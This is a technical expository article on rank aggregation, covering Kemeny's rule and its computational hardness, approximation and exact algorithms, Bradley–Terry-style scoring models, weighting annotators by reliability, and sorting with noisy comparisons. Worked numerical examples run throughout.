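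If two sets of votes each make the same outcome the most likely under such a model, the two sets together do too, because their combined likelihood is the product of the separate likelihoods. So a rule that picks the same outcome for each set but a different one for the two combined can't be a maximum-likelihood rule.

Ranked pairs fails the test badly. Conitzer and Sandholm construct two sets of votes over four items. Ranked pairs gives the ranking A, B, C, D for each set but B, C, D, A for the two combined, so A falls from first to last. In both sets D beats A by a large margin, but even larger wins overrule that result. These are A over B and B over D in one set, and A over C and C over D in the other. When the votes are pooled, each of those chains has strong support from only half the voters, while D's win over A has strong support from both halves and becomes the largest of all.

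Copeland's rule also fails, as do maximin, which scores each item by its worst head-to-head result, and Bucklin's rule, which counts first places, then adds second places, then third, until an item has a majority. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the item with the fewest first places, passes when applied to full rankings but not when applied to winners alone. Suppose six voters rank B, A, C, four rank A, B, C and three rank C, A, B. C is eliminated first, and A then beats B by 7–6. A second group of thirteen voters, with the same rankings except that B and C are swapped, also elects A. When the two groups are combined, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so A is eliminated first.

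Rules that award fixed points for each place on the ballot, such as plurality and Borda's, pass in both senses. For rankings, Conitzer and Sandholm justify Borda's rule with a model of how votes depend on the true order. With three items, the probability of a vote is proportional to 3 raised to the number of Borda points it gives the truly best item, times 2 raised to the number it gives the second best. A voter then gives the correct order 37.5% of the time, swaps the top two items 25% of the time, and swaps the bottom two 19% of the time. So voters in this model find the top two items harder to order than the bottom two. That might fit a contest between two excellent items and a poor one, but it would be an odd assumption if one item were much better than the others.

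A rule that fails the test can still be accurate. Copeland's rule or ranked pairs may find the truth nearly as often as the ideal rule, and Conitzer and Sandholm leave open whether some maximum-likelihood rule closely resembles them. But no set of assumptions about independent voters would make either rule always the best guess.

### Why the minimum is hard to find

One can check all six orders of three items by hand, but twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Finding the best order without checking most of the others requires some structure in the problem, and in the worst case there doesn't seem to be enough.

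The difficulty is clearer when the majority contests are drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each winner to the loser labelled with the winning margin. In any order, each pair produces at least as many disagreements as the losing side has votes. Each arrow that points from a lower item to a higher one adds its margin to that minimum. In the five-voter example the minimum is 4. A, B, C has exactly 4 disagreements, and B, A, C has 5 because it goes against A's win over B. Finding a Kemeny ranking is therefore equivalent to finding the set of arrows with the smallest total margin that can be reversed to leave no cycle, which computer scientists call the minimum feedback arc set problem.

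John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001) wanted to merge results from several search engines, which meant few voters and a great many items. They proved that the problem is still NP-hard with four voters, or any larger even number. With two voters it is easy, because each pair they disagree on adds one disagreement whichever way it is ordered, so either voter's own ranking is optimal.

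Whether Kemeny's rule is NP-hard for three voters was an open question for 25 years, until two proofs in July 2026 showed that it is. Odd numbers of voters are harder to analyse because they never produce ties, so there is an arrow between every two items and less freedom to encode another problem. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) starts from the known hard problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. Each node becomes a group of items with two internal orders, one for each side, that produce equally few disagreements. Each link becomes two extra items. One can be placed with fewer disagreements if at least one end of the link is on the left, and the other if at least one end is on the right. Both can be placed with fewer disagreements only when the link runs between the sides, so the ranking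 with the fewest disagreements gives the best division.

OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found this construction. Peters reports that the model produced a proof for five voters after working alone for about 6 hours and 45 minutes. It then found one for three voters in roughly four hours, given the earlier proof and notes from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Peters simplified the argument with help from both models and wrote the paper himself. He and Claude models checked the construction in Lean, a language for machine-verified proofs.

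Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved the same result and also showed how much agreement between voters removes the hardness. If more than two thirds of the voters agree on every pair, the majorities form a ranking, and that ranking is the only Kemeny ranking. The majorities can't form a cycle such as A over B, B over C, C over A because each voter's ranking agrees with at most two of the three results, so average support for them is at most two thirds. If the guaranteed support is two thirds or less, the problem is NP-hard for any fixed number of voters from three upwards. With three voters, it is hard even when every pair splits 2–1. Checking whether a proposed ranking is optimal is also hard in these cases.

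These results concern the worst possible profiles. If the conflicts come from random, independent errors, some fast algorithms find the most likely order with high probability, as the later section on sorting with noisy comparisons explains.

### Quick approximations

Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman published a very simple approximate method in 2005. It works like the sorting algorithm quicksort:

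1. Choose one item at random as the pivot.
2. Put every item that beats the pivot by a majority above it, and every item that loses to the pivot below it. Ties can go either way.
3. Do the same within the upper group and within the lower group, until no group has more than one item.

With the five voters, every pivot gives A, B, C because there is no cycle. With the eleven voters, pivot B gives A, B, C with 12 disagreements, pivot C gives B, C, A with 14, and pivot A gives C, A, B with 18. The average is about 14.7 disagreements, 22% above the minimum.

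The method wrongly overrules a result when it puts two items on opposite sides of a pivot, in the wrong order, without checking their own contest. With pivot A, C goes above A and B goes below it, so C ends up above B even though B beat C 9–2. Leaving ties aside, this can happen only if the pivot and the two items form a cycle, and any order must overrule at least one result in each cycle. Since the pivot is random, each of the three results is equally likely to be the one the method overrules. If every contest counts equally, the expected number of overruled results is therefore at most three times the minimum.

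For contests with vote shares, Ostovari and Zarei (2026), in *Improved Combinatorial Approximation for Feedback Arc Set and Rank Aggregation*, give a guaranteed ratio of 5 when the shares can be arbitrary and 2 when they satisfy a triangle inequality. The inequality requires that the share of voters who prefer A to C is at most the share who prefer A to B plus the share who prefer B to C. Full rankings always satisfy this inequality, because anyone who puts A above C must put A above B or B above C.

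Their own version places items more cautiously. An item goes above the pivot if more than two thirds of the voters prefer it to the pivot, and below if fewer than one third do. In between, its side is random, with odds that depend on the vote share. For arbitrary shares, the probability of going above the pivot is the share itself. The table compares the guarantees, each of which is the largest possible ratio between a method's expected disagreements and the minimum.

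| Method | Full rankings | Arbitrary vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by Borda score | 5 | 5 |
| Random pivot, majority decides | 2 | 5 |
| Random pivot, chance decides close contests | 5/3 | 3 |
| Linear programming with rounding | 1.5 | 2.127 |

Van Zuylen and Williamson (2009), in *Deterministic Pivoting Algorithms for Constrained Ranking and Clustering Problems*, removed the randomness from the pivot method, and Ostovari and Zarei credit them with a ratio of 4 for arbitrary shares. Another option is to minimise Spearman's footrule, the total number of places by which items move between the group's ranking and the voters' rankings. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) gives a ratio of 2 for this method.

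A ratio of 2 is a modest guarantee, because adopting the ranking of a randomly chosen voter also achieves it on average. The distance between her ranking and any other voter's is at most the sum of their distances from the Kemeny ranking, so averaging over the choice of voter gives at most twice the minimum. For the original five voters, this method has 4.8 expected disagreements, against a minimum of 4. The pivot method is attractive because it is fast and preserves majority preferences wherever there are no cycles, but the worst-case ratio measures neither advantage.

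Linear programming has better guarantees because it first solves a relaxed problem in which a pair can be, say, 70% in one order and 30% in the other. But for n items it needs on the order of n² variables and n³ constraints, or about a million variables and a billion constraints for a thousand items.

In 2007 Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy presented an approximation scheme that, for any ε above zero, finds an order with at most 1 + ε times the minimum number of disagreements. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of items but doubly exponentially with 1/ε. For an error of 10%, 1/ε is 10, and a function such as 2^(2^x) exceeds 10³⁰⁰ at x = 10. Ostovari and Zarei regard the scheme as significant only in theory.

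### What exact solvers manage

A program can find the best order exactly without checking every order. Placing an item below a given set of others adds the same number of disagreements however those others are arranged, so the program can find the best order for every small set of items and build up to larger ones. Twenty items form about a million sets, and each additional item doubles that number, so the method becomes impractical somewhere past thirty items.

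Beyond that, solvers rely on the votes being lopsided in places. If every item in one group beats every item outside it by a majority, the whole group ranks above the rest, and the solver can order the two parts separately. More refined rules use the vote counts to prove that one item must rank above another in an optimal ranking. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) combines such rules with integer programming and this partitioning, and reports solving problems with up to a thousand items.

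That is a large improvement on 2006, when a desktop computer could not solve certain randomly generated elections with forty candidates and five voters in a reasonable time. But the number of candidates is a poor guide to difficulty. A thousand items can split into many small problems if most of the majorities are clear, while a few dozen may not split at all if the votes are close and many cycles overlap.

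## Bradley–Terry and other models that give each item a score

Under Condorcet's error model, a voter is as likely to misorder two treatments that save almost the same number of patients as two that differ widely. It seems more natural to assume that mistakes become rarer as the difference grows. Several models make this assumption by giving each item a score and using the gap between two scores to determine how often one item beats the other.

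In the running example, three voters rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. Bradley–Terry, the most widely used of these models, gives B the highest score, although A beat B 3–2. Borda's rule also puts B first, and the two methods always give the same order when voters compare every pair equally often.

### From scores to probabilities

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927. Each item i has a score sᵢ. When a judge looks at the item, she forms an impression equal to sᵢ plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution, and she prefers whichever item makes the stronger impression. With the unit chosen so that the difference between two errors has variance 1,

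P(i beats j) = Φ(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician, published a close relative of this model in 1929 for rating players in tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it again in 1952. It replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve σ:

P(i beats j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

If we write vᵢ for e^sᵢ, which Zermelo called the item's playing strength, the formula becomes vᵢ / (vᵢ + vⱼ). An item with three times the strength of another beats it three times out of four. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so we can fix one score at 0. The two curves have almost the same shape after rescaling and differ mainly for very lopsided pairs.

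The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings. It builds a ranking from the top down, drawing each item from those that remain with probability proportional to its strength. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability vA/(vA + vB + vC) × vB/(vB + vC). Fitted to the five voters' rankings, the model also puts B first and gives it a 62% chance of ranking above A.

In this model, the relative chances of choosing A and B don't depend on what else is available. This is a probabilistic version of Arrow's independence condition. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) mention the standard objection in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to choose a car or a red bus. If a blue bus is added that differs only in colour from the red one, the model gives each vehicle a one-third chance, though the commuter would presumably still take the car half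 the time.

The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models share a stronger restriction. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A's win rate against C must be at least the larger of those two rates. The five voters' shares violate this condition because A beat B 60% of the time and B beat C every time, but A beat C only 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce those three numbers, or a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. Ten items have 45 pairs but only nine scores to adjust, so the model will usually get some pairs wrong. The later section on leaderboards discusses how well it describes real votes.

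### Finding the most probable scores

Let wᵢⱼ be the number of times item i beat item j, and nᵢⱼ the number of times voters compared them. If the votes are independent, the logarithm of their probability is

ℓ(s) = Σ wᵢⱼ · log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of items. Maximum likelihood picks the scores that make ℓ as large as possible.

Such scores may not exist. If an item wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so it has no finite estimate. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a unique finite solution exists exactly when, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. The five voters' rankings only just meet this condition. C has two votes against A, A has three against B, and B has all five against C, so a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. If the two minority voters had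 ranked A above C, C would have had no wins and its score would have fallen without limit. The usual remedies are to penalise large scores or to add a few fictitious votes.

Zermelo also supplied an algorithm:

1. Give every item strength 1.
2. For each item i, add up nᵢⱼ / (vᵢ + vⱼ) over all its opponents j, and divide the item's total wins by that sum. The result is its new strength.
3. Rescale the strengths, for example so that C has strength 1, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

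The first round divides A's six wins by 5/2 + 5/2, which gives 1.2. B gets 7/5 = 1.4 and C gets 2/5 = 0.4. Rescaling turns these scores into 3, 3.5 and 1.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.51 | 4.39 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.51 | 4.57 | 1 |
| Limit | 3.46 | 4.69 | 1 |

Taking logarithms of the limits gives scores of 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The fitted chance that A beats B is 3.46/(3.46 + 4.69), or 42%, although A won 60% of those votes.

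Zermelo's algorithm can be slow, and in 2023 Mark Newman found an update that usually converges much faster. According to Fang and colleagues, the speedup depends on updating the items one at a time, and updating them all at once can fail to converge when nearly all the comparisons pair an item from one group with an item from another. Chess organisations use a cruder method, the Elo system, which moves both players' scores a small step after each game in the direction that makes the result more probable.

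### Why the fitted order is Borda's

The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x). When we raise item i's score slightly, each of its wins over j therefore adds 1 − σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) to the slope of ℓ, and each of its losses to j subtracts σ(sᵢ − sⱼ). Adding these up gives

∂ℓ/∂sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ − Σⱼ nᵢⱼ · σ(sᵢ − sⱼ).

The slope is zero at the maximum, so

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ · σ(sᵢ − sⱼ).

The left side is the number of comparisons the item won, and the right side is the number the fitted model expects it to win. The two match for every item, though they need not match for any particular pair:

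| | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes cast, of 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Votes expected | 2.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

A's expected votes are 2.1 + 3.9 = 6, as observed. B's are 2.9 + 4.1 = 7, and C's are 1.1 + 0.9 = 2.

Now suppose that voters compare every pair the same number of times, m. An item's total wins, Wᵢ, is then its Borda score. Add m/2 to both sides of the equation, which is what an item would expect to win in m comparisons with itself:

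Wᵢ + m/2 = m · Σⱼ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where j now runs over all the items, including i. The right side is f(sᵢ), where f(t) = m · Σⱼ σ(t − sⱼ). This function is the same for every item, and it increases with t because every term does. One item therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score, which completes the proof.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that sets actual wins equal to expected wins to Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford, and Henry Daniels (1969) and Thomas Jech (1983) restated it. All of them assumed that the model had generated the votes. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) contains the closest earlier statement of the theorem about Borda scores. The proof does not require the model to be true, so the theorem applies equally to doctors who make mistakes,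 friends who want different things, and the annotators behind a reward model, who are discussed in a later section.

When all pairs are compared equally often, the scores depend only on each item's total wins. Suppose two voters rank A, B, C, two rank B, A, C and one ranks C, B, A. B now beats A 3–2, but the totals are still 6, 7 and 2, so the scores are the same as for the original five voters. The scores can therefore be the same whether most people prefer A to B or B to A. Of all the sets of pairwise probabilities that match the items' totals, the fit gives the one with the highest entropy, meaning the least committed.

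Removing C puts A on top, as it does under Borda's rule. Luce's axiom keeps the relative chances of choosing A and B fixed when C is removed, but only if their strengths stay the same, and refitting the model without C changes those strengths.

Expected wins are guaranteed to match actual wins only with the logistic curve. Fitting Thurstone's normal curve gives extra weight to errors on lopsided pairs. When fitted to the same fifteen votes, Thurstone's model still ranks B first, but its expected wins are 5.94 for A and 7.10 for B, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

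Kemeny's order, A, B, C, is also a maximum-likelihood answer, under Condorcet's error model. Choosing between the two orders on statistical grounds requires choosing between their error models, and fifteen votes are too few for that. The votes are only about 1.4 times as probable under the fitted Bradley–Terry model as under Condorcet's model with its best-fitting accuracy of 73%, and Bradley–Terry has one more adjustable parameter.

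### When the match with Borda breaks

Real comparisons are rarely spread evenly. Suppose A and B are compared fifty times, with A still winning 60% of the votes, while the other two pairs keep their original five votes each. The fit now has to match 33 wins for A and 25 for B, which gives A a score of 1.55 and B 1.24. This almost exactly reverses the earlier result, even though no majority has changed and the only difference is the number of votes between A and B.

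Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for a common case in which some items can be compared more often than others. If both items in each comparison are drawn at random from the same distribution, the fitted scores rank items by their average chance of beating an item drawn from that distribution. With the five voters' preferences, B comes first if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and A comes first if C makes up less.

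When the schedule of comparisons is less regular, the model's ranking can differ from any ranking based on counting wins. Suppose A beats B 3–2, B beats C 9–1, and nobody compares A with C. B has won 73% of its comparisons and A only 60%, but the model puts A first because A's only opponent was B. It also gives A a 93% chance of beating C. This use of indirect evidence is the model's main advantage over simply counting wins. Fang and colleagues note that counting wins does not use such evidence. However, the prediction about A and C depends entirely on the model being right.

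Spectral methods can depart from Borda's order even when comparisons are spread equally across pairs. The best known is Rank Centrality, which Negahban and colleagues introduced in *Rank Centrality* (2012). It scores items using a random walk. Each step picks an opponent of the current item and moves there with probability equal to the opponent's share of the votes between the two, and otherwise stays put. An item's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. If the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the scores are proportional to the items' strengths vᵢ. *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) explains that this is because the flow from i to j, vᵢ × vⱼ/(vᵢ + vⱼ), then equals the flow from j to i.

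When the votes don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, Rank Centrality gives more credit for beating a highly ranked item. If we double the five voters to ten and one of the four minority voters moves A from last place to second, A beats B 6–4 and C 7–3, and B beats C 10–0. The Borda scores are 13 for A, 14 for B and 3 for C, so Bradley–Terry puts B first. Rank Centrality puts A first, because its random walk spends 46.8% of the time at A, 45.0% at B and 8.3% at C. The walk is seldom at C, so B gains little from its unanimous win over C.

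Fang and colleagues explain that Rank Centrality is the first round of an iterative method that keeps reweighting the random walk and ends at the maximum-likelihood scores. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) found that neither method has a fundamental advantage in identifying the best K items when the model holds. The choice between them matters most when the data don't fit the model.

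### Errors when comparisons are sparse

With thousands of items, most pairs go uncompared, and the accuracy of the scores depends on how the comparisons connect the items. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error for every pair of n items at once. With probability at least 1 − 1/n², and up to a constant factor, the error in the estimated difference sᵢ − sⱼ is at most

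√(Rᵢⱼ · log n) + (log n)² / λ.

Rᵢⱼ is the electrical resistance between i and j in a network where each comparison is a one-ohm resistor connecting the two items compared. Five direct comparisons give a resistance of 0.2 ohms. In the running example, A and B are also connected through C by a route with a resistance of 0.4 ohms, which lowers the total resistance to about 0.13 ohms. Indirect comparisons thus improve the estimate, though long chains contribute less. The spectral gap λ measures how well connected the whole network is, and it is small if only a few comparisons join two large groups. The bound requires λ to grow faster than (log n)² and the true scores to stay within a fixed range.

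A simpler version applies when each pair has at least a probability p of being compared, independently of the others. The largest error is then at most of the order of

√(log n / (np)) + (log n)² / (np),

so all the scores become accurate together if np, roughly the smallest expected number of opponents per item, grows faster than (log n)². Below about log n opponents, some items will probably have none at all, and no method could place them. For a thousand items, log n is about 7 and its square about 48. These figures show how the requirement grows and can't serve as a recipe, because the theorem leaves the constants open.

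Earlier work had already reduced the number of opponents needed per item to the order of log n, but only for designs in which every pair is equally likely to be compared. The new result needs slightly more data but allows some pairs to be compared far more often than others, which is useful in practice because popular items usually attract most of the comparisons. Less than three weeks earlier, a survey by the same three researchers and Fang had listed a general theory for such uneven designs as an open problem.

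These bounds assume that the model is true and the votes are independent. If the model is wrong, more data only makes the estimates converge on the wrong values. But with little data, random error is the bigger worry. The same electrical calculation, with each comparison weighted by how uncertain its outcome is, gives a rough standard error. For the original five voters, B's lead over A is 0.31 with a standard error of about 0.8, which is too small a lead to be confident that B is better.

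### Annotators of unequal reliability

So far every vote has counted the same. If some annotators are more careful than others, one can give each annotator u a precision rᵤ and assume that

P(u prefers i to j) = F(rᵤ · (sᵢ − sⱼ)),

where F is the normal or the logistic curve. An annotator with a precision of zero tosses a coin, and one with a very high precision almost always picks the item with the higher score. With the logistic curve, actual and expected wins still match at the maximum, but each annotator's votes count in proportion to her precision.

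Nobody knows the precisions in advance, so they have to be estimated from the same votes as the scores. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, start with all scores at 0 and all precisions at 1. They then repeatedly adjust both in small steps that raise the likelihood, keeping the average score at 0 and, optionally, the average precision at 1. An annotator whose votes agree with the current scores gets more weight, which then pulls the scores towards her votes.

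Xie and colleagues prove that, if annotators differ in precision and the model is otherwise correct, its scores have a smaller variance in large samples than those from a model that treats all annotators alike. The simpler model also generally converges to different scores, so variance alone doesn't measure the difference in accuracy.

Their experiments include 12,728 judgements by 624 annotators about which of two texts is harder to read, with 490 texts of known difficulty. They measured how closely a ranking matched the true order using Kendall's tau correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 on average for a random one.

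| Model | One reliability for all | Reliability per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.340 | 0.354 (CrowdBT) |
| Thurstone | 0.338 | 0.339 (CrowdTCV) |
| Xie and colleagues' best version | – | 0.375 |

Ignoring ties, an increase from 0.340 to 0.375 reduces the share of pairs in the wrong order from about 33% to 31%. This gain is modest, perhaps because each annotator made only about twenty judgements, which is little evidence of how reliable she is. The best version also had a larger squared error than plain Bradley–Terry, 8.7 against 7.8, so it improved the order of the texts but not the size of the gaps between their scores.

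Reading difficulty has something close to a right answer, and Xie and colleagues explicitly treat disagreement as a difference in expertise, not preference. The method can go badly wrong when that assumption doesn't hold. Suppose the five voters are friends choosing a restaurant, and each gets her own precision. The likelihood is highest when the precisions of the three who rank A, B, C grow without limit and those of the other two fall to zero. The winner then changes from B to A, because the model treats the three as infallible and the other two as answering at random, even though those two gave perfectly coherent answers and agreed with each other on every pair.

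CrowdBT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, estimates the probability that an annotator's answer follows the common scores. If that probability falls below one half, her votes count in reverse. This could happen to the two minority voters, who contradict the order A, B, C on two pairs out of three. A safeguard that works well against someone who clicks at random or deliberately picks the worse answer can therefore also cancel or reverse the votes of a group with different tastes.

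Repeating questions would help to tell careless judges from dissenters. Another option is a mixture model, in which several groups of voters each have their own scores. Fang and colleagues describe these models as notoriously hard to analyse. With three items and two groups, there are five unknowns (two free scores for each group and the groups' relative size), but the votes give only three pairwise shares. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that pairwise shares almost always suffice to identify two groups if there are at least five items and voters compare every pair. With fewer items, one would need to know which votes came from the same person.

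## Sorting with noisy comparisons: how many are needed

Comparing every pair of 1,000 items once takes 499,500 comparisons. If nobody makes mistakes, a good sorting method needs only about 10,000, because it uses earlier answers to choose the next pair. Errors raise that number by an amount that depends on whether repeating a comparison can give a different answer.

Suppose there is a true order and each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. This is Condorcet's error model, except that p is now the chance of a wrong answer, as is usual in work on sorting, so judges who are right 60% of the time have p = 0.4.

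In one version of the problem, repeating a comparison gives a fresh answer, for example from a new judge, and enough repeats will settle any pair. In the other, each pair gets only one answer, because the comparison can't be repeated or would give the same result. Two football teams may meet only once in a season, and an expert who misjudges a pair today may well make the same mistake tomorrow. New judges give fresh answers only if their errors are independent, which isn't the case when the same evidence misleads them all.

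### When a repeated question gets a fresh answer

There are n! possible orders of n items, and each answer provides at most one bit of information, so sorting takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons even without errors. For large n this is close to n log₂ n. Binary insertion comes close to this minimum. It keeps a sorted list and compares each new item with the middle item of the list, then with the middle item of whichever half the new item belongs in, and so on until only one possible position is left.

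One wrong answer can permanently send an item to the wrong half. One remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. At p = 0.1, a majority of three is still wrong 2.8% of the time, or about 280 times in 10,000 comparisons. Reducing the expected number of mistakes to about 0.01 takes 21 answers per comparison, or 210,000 in all. Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Sorting Capacity*, explain why no fixed number of repeats is enough as the list grows. The number of repeats has to rise with log n, so the total number of answers rises with n (log n)².

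Stopping as soon as one item is far enough ahead takes fewer answers. At p = 0.1, each answer changes the odds by a factor of 9, so a lead of six has about a two-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Reaching that lead takes 7.5 answers on average, compared with 21 for a fixed panel of similar reliability. The total number of answers still grows as n (log n)², because longer lists need larger leads.

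Noisy binary search removes the extra factor of log n. It assigns a probability to every gap in the list and updates all of them after each answer. For example, a new item going into a list of seven has eight possible gaps, all equally likely at first. If the new item beats the middle one, the four gaps above the middle share 90% of the probability and the four below share 10%. The next comparison is with the item that divides the probability most evenly, here the second from the top. If the first answer was wrong, later answers will gradually move the probability back down, so the search can continue without being sure of each step. In 1994 Uriel Feige and colleagues used a related search, which backs up when it seems to have made a mistake, to sort with a number of comparisons proportional to n log n.

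Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the exact constant. To sort n items with a chance of error that vanishes as n grows, it is both necessary and sufficient to make about

[ 1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) · log₂((1 − p)/p)) ] · n log₂ n

comparisons, where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the number of bits of information in one answer.

The first term comes from finding roughly where each item belongs. An order contains about n log₂ n bits, and at p = 0.1 each answer provides only 0.53 of a bit, so this takes 1.88 comparisons for every one that error-free sorting would need. The second term comes from checking neighbours. Even someone who already had the correct list would have to confirm each of its n − 1 neighbouring pairs with a chance of error below 1/n, or there would probably be a mistake somewhere. At p = 0.1 this adds 0.39 comparisons, for a total of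 2.28.

Both terms count because the same comparisons cannot serve both purposes. To show this, Gu and Xu consider an easier problem in which the true order is cut into blocks of log n neighbouring items. Comparing two items from the same block reveals for certain that they share a block, but not which is better. Sorting the blocks still takes nearly as many comparisons as the first term, and none of these comparisons helps to order the items within a block.

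Their algorithm separates the two jobs in much the same way. It first sorts a random sample of n/log n items, which takes few comparisons because the sample is small. It then uses noisy binary search to place every other item between two members of the sample, allowing a fairly loose error rate of 1/log n. Finally, it sorts each of the resulting small groups very accurately and repairs the few misplacements. Pure insertion needs more comparisons because it has to place each item with near certainty, by checking it carefully against the item above and the item below. This takes about two careful checks per item, although a finished list has only one neighbouring pair per item.

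| At p = 0.1 | Multiple of n log₂ n | For 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 10,000 |
| First term only | 1.88 | 18,800 |
| Gu and Xu's optimum | 2.28 | 22,700 |
| Best possible with pure insertion | 2.67 | 26,600 |
| Wang and colleagues' insertion method | 3.77 | 37,500 |

The last column is only a guide, because the theorem holds as n goes to infinity. Gu and Xu ignore terms that grow as n log log n, and for 1,000 items log₂ log₂ n is a third of log₂ n. Even without errors, the minimum for 1,000 items is log₂(1000!), or about 8,530 comparisons, rather than 10,000.

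The number of comparisons needed rises steeply as judges become less accurate. At p = 0.4 the multiple is 43, or about 430,000 comparisons for 1,000 items, which is nearly as many as comparing every pair once. When p is close to 0.5, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

### When the answer never changes

If repeating a comparison always gives the same answer, no method can reliably recover the true order of a long list. Two neighbours in the true order have the same relation to every other item, so only their direct comparison can show which ranks higher. With 1,000 items and a probability p = 0.1 that each comparison is wrong, about 100 of the 999 neighbouring pairs will have a wrong answer that the other comparisons can't correct.

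With only one noisy answer per pair, we can recover the true order only approximately. In *Noisy sorting without resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2008) studied the maximum-likelihood order, which is the one that contradicts the fewest answers. This is Kemeny's rule applied to those answers. They measured how many places each item lies from its true position and proved two bounds that hold with high probability. The total of these shifts is of order n, so the average item is off by a constant number of places however long the list is. The largest shift is of order log n.

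The first bound comes from comparing how unlikely a bad order is with how many bad orders there are. An order that reverses D pairs fits the answers at least as well as the true order only if at least half of the answers for those pairs are wrong. This has probability at most e^(−2Dγ²), where γ = 1/2 − p. At p = 0.1, the bound is about 4% for D = 10 and about one in 10¹⁴ for D = 100. The number of orders whose total shift is at most cn grows only exponentially with n, so once c is large enough, the probabilities are small enough to make up for the number of orders.

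For the second bound, suppose the maximum-likelihood order moves one item m places from its true position. Then either about half of the comparisons between that item and the items it passed are wrong, which is exponentially unlikely in m, or many items around it are also far from their true positions. Applying the first bound to that stretch of the list shows that the second case is very unlikely too.

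Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues proved in *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (2017) that no method, however slow, can improve on either order of magnitude. Some items must end up several places out of position. For example, among 1,000 items at p = 0.1, about one will have lost by mistake to all three items just below it, and placing it below them then fits the data better.

Finding the maximum-likelihood order is NP-hard in general, but Braverman and Mossel's algorithm does it in polynomial time with high probability. It adds items one at a time and keeps the best order of those added so far. The best orders before and after an addition are both close to the true order, so no item has to move more than k places, where k is of the order of log n. Only items near the two ends of a stretch of the list can therefore move into or out of it. That leaves at most 2^(4k) possible sets of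 items for each stretch, which is a fixed power of n when k is proportional to log n. The algorithm finds the best order for each possible set in short stretches, then combines these orders into longer ones.

This doesn't contradict the hardness proofs, which concern the worst possible tables. Those tables contain conflicts carefully arranged so that very different orders are almost equally good. Independent errors around a true order almost never produce such a table, and the algorithm may fail when they do. Braverman and Mossel note in a fuller version of the work, *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009), that the algorithm isn't even a good approximate method for arbitrary tables.

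The original algorithm is not practical. According to Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, its analysis gives an upper bound on the running time of n to the power 3 + f(p), where f(p) is roughly 110,525/(1 − 2p)⁴. At p = 0.1 that exponent is about 270,000, though the actual running time may be lower than the bound.

Simpler methods are fast but less accurate. Sorting by number of wins, which is Borda's rule when every pair has one answer, misplaces items because the random variation in an item's total is much larger than the gap between neighbours. Among 1,000 items at p = 0.1, an item's total has a standard deviation of about 9.5 wins, while neighbours differ by only 0.8 of a win on average. A typical item therefore ends up about a dozen places out, and this figure grows with √n. *Sorting from Noisy Information*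 reports that the chance that the truly best item has the most wins falls roughly as 1/√n.

Quicksort, the pivot method described earlier for approximating Kemeny's rule, does worse. One wrong answer against a pivot puts an item on the wrong side of the pivot and of everything whose true position is between the two. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) calculates that the expected number of reversed pairs is close to pn² when p is small. With 1,000 items and one wrong answer in a hundred, that is about 10,000 reversed pairs, twice the expected number of wrong answers in the whole table. In the maximum-likelihood order, the number of reversed pairs grows only in proportion to n.

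Geissmann and colleagues' 2017 method improves on counting wins by discarding comparisons once they are no longer needed. It ranks items by all their wins, then halves the range of comparisons it counts, so that each item's new position depends only on results against nearby items. Repeating this step removes the random error from comparisons with distant items. The method takes time of order n² and achieves the best possible order of accuracy for p below 1/16, though in experiments it seemed to work up to about 1/5.

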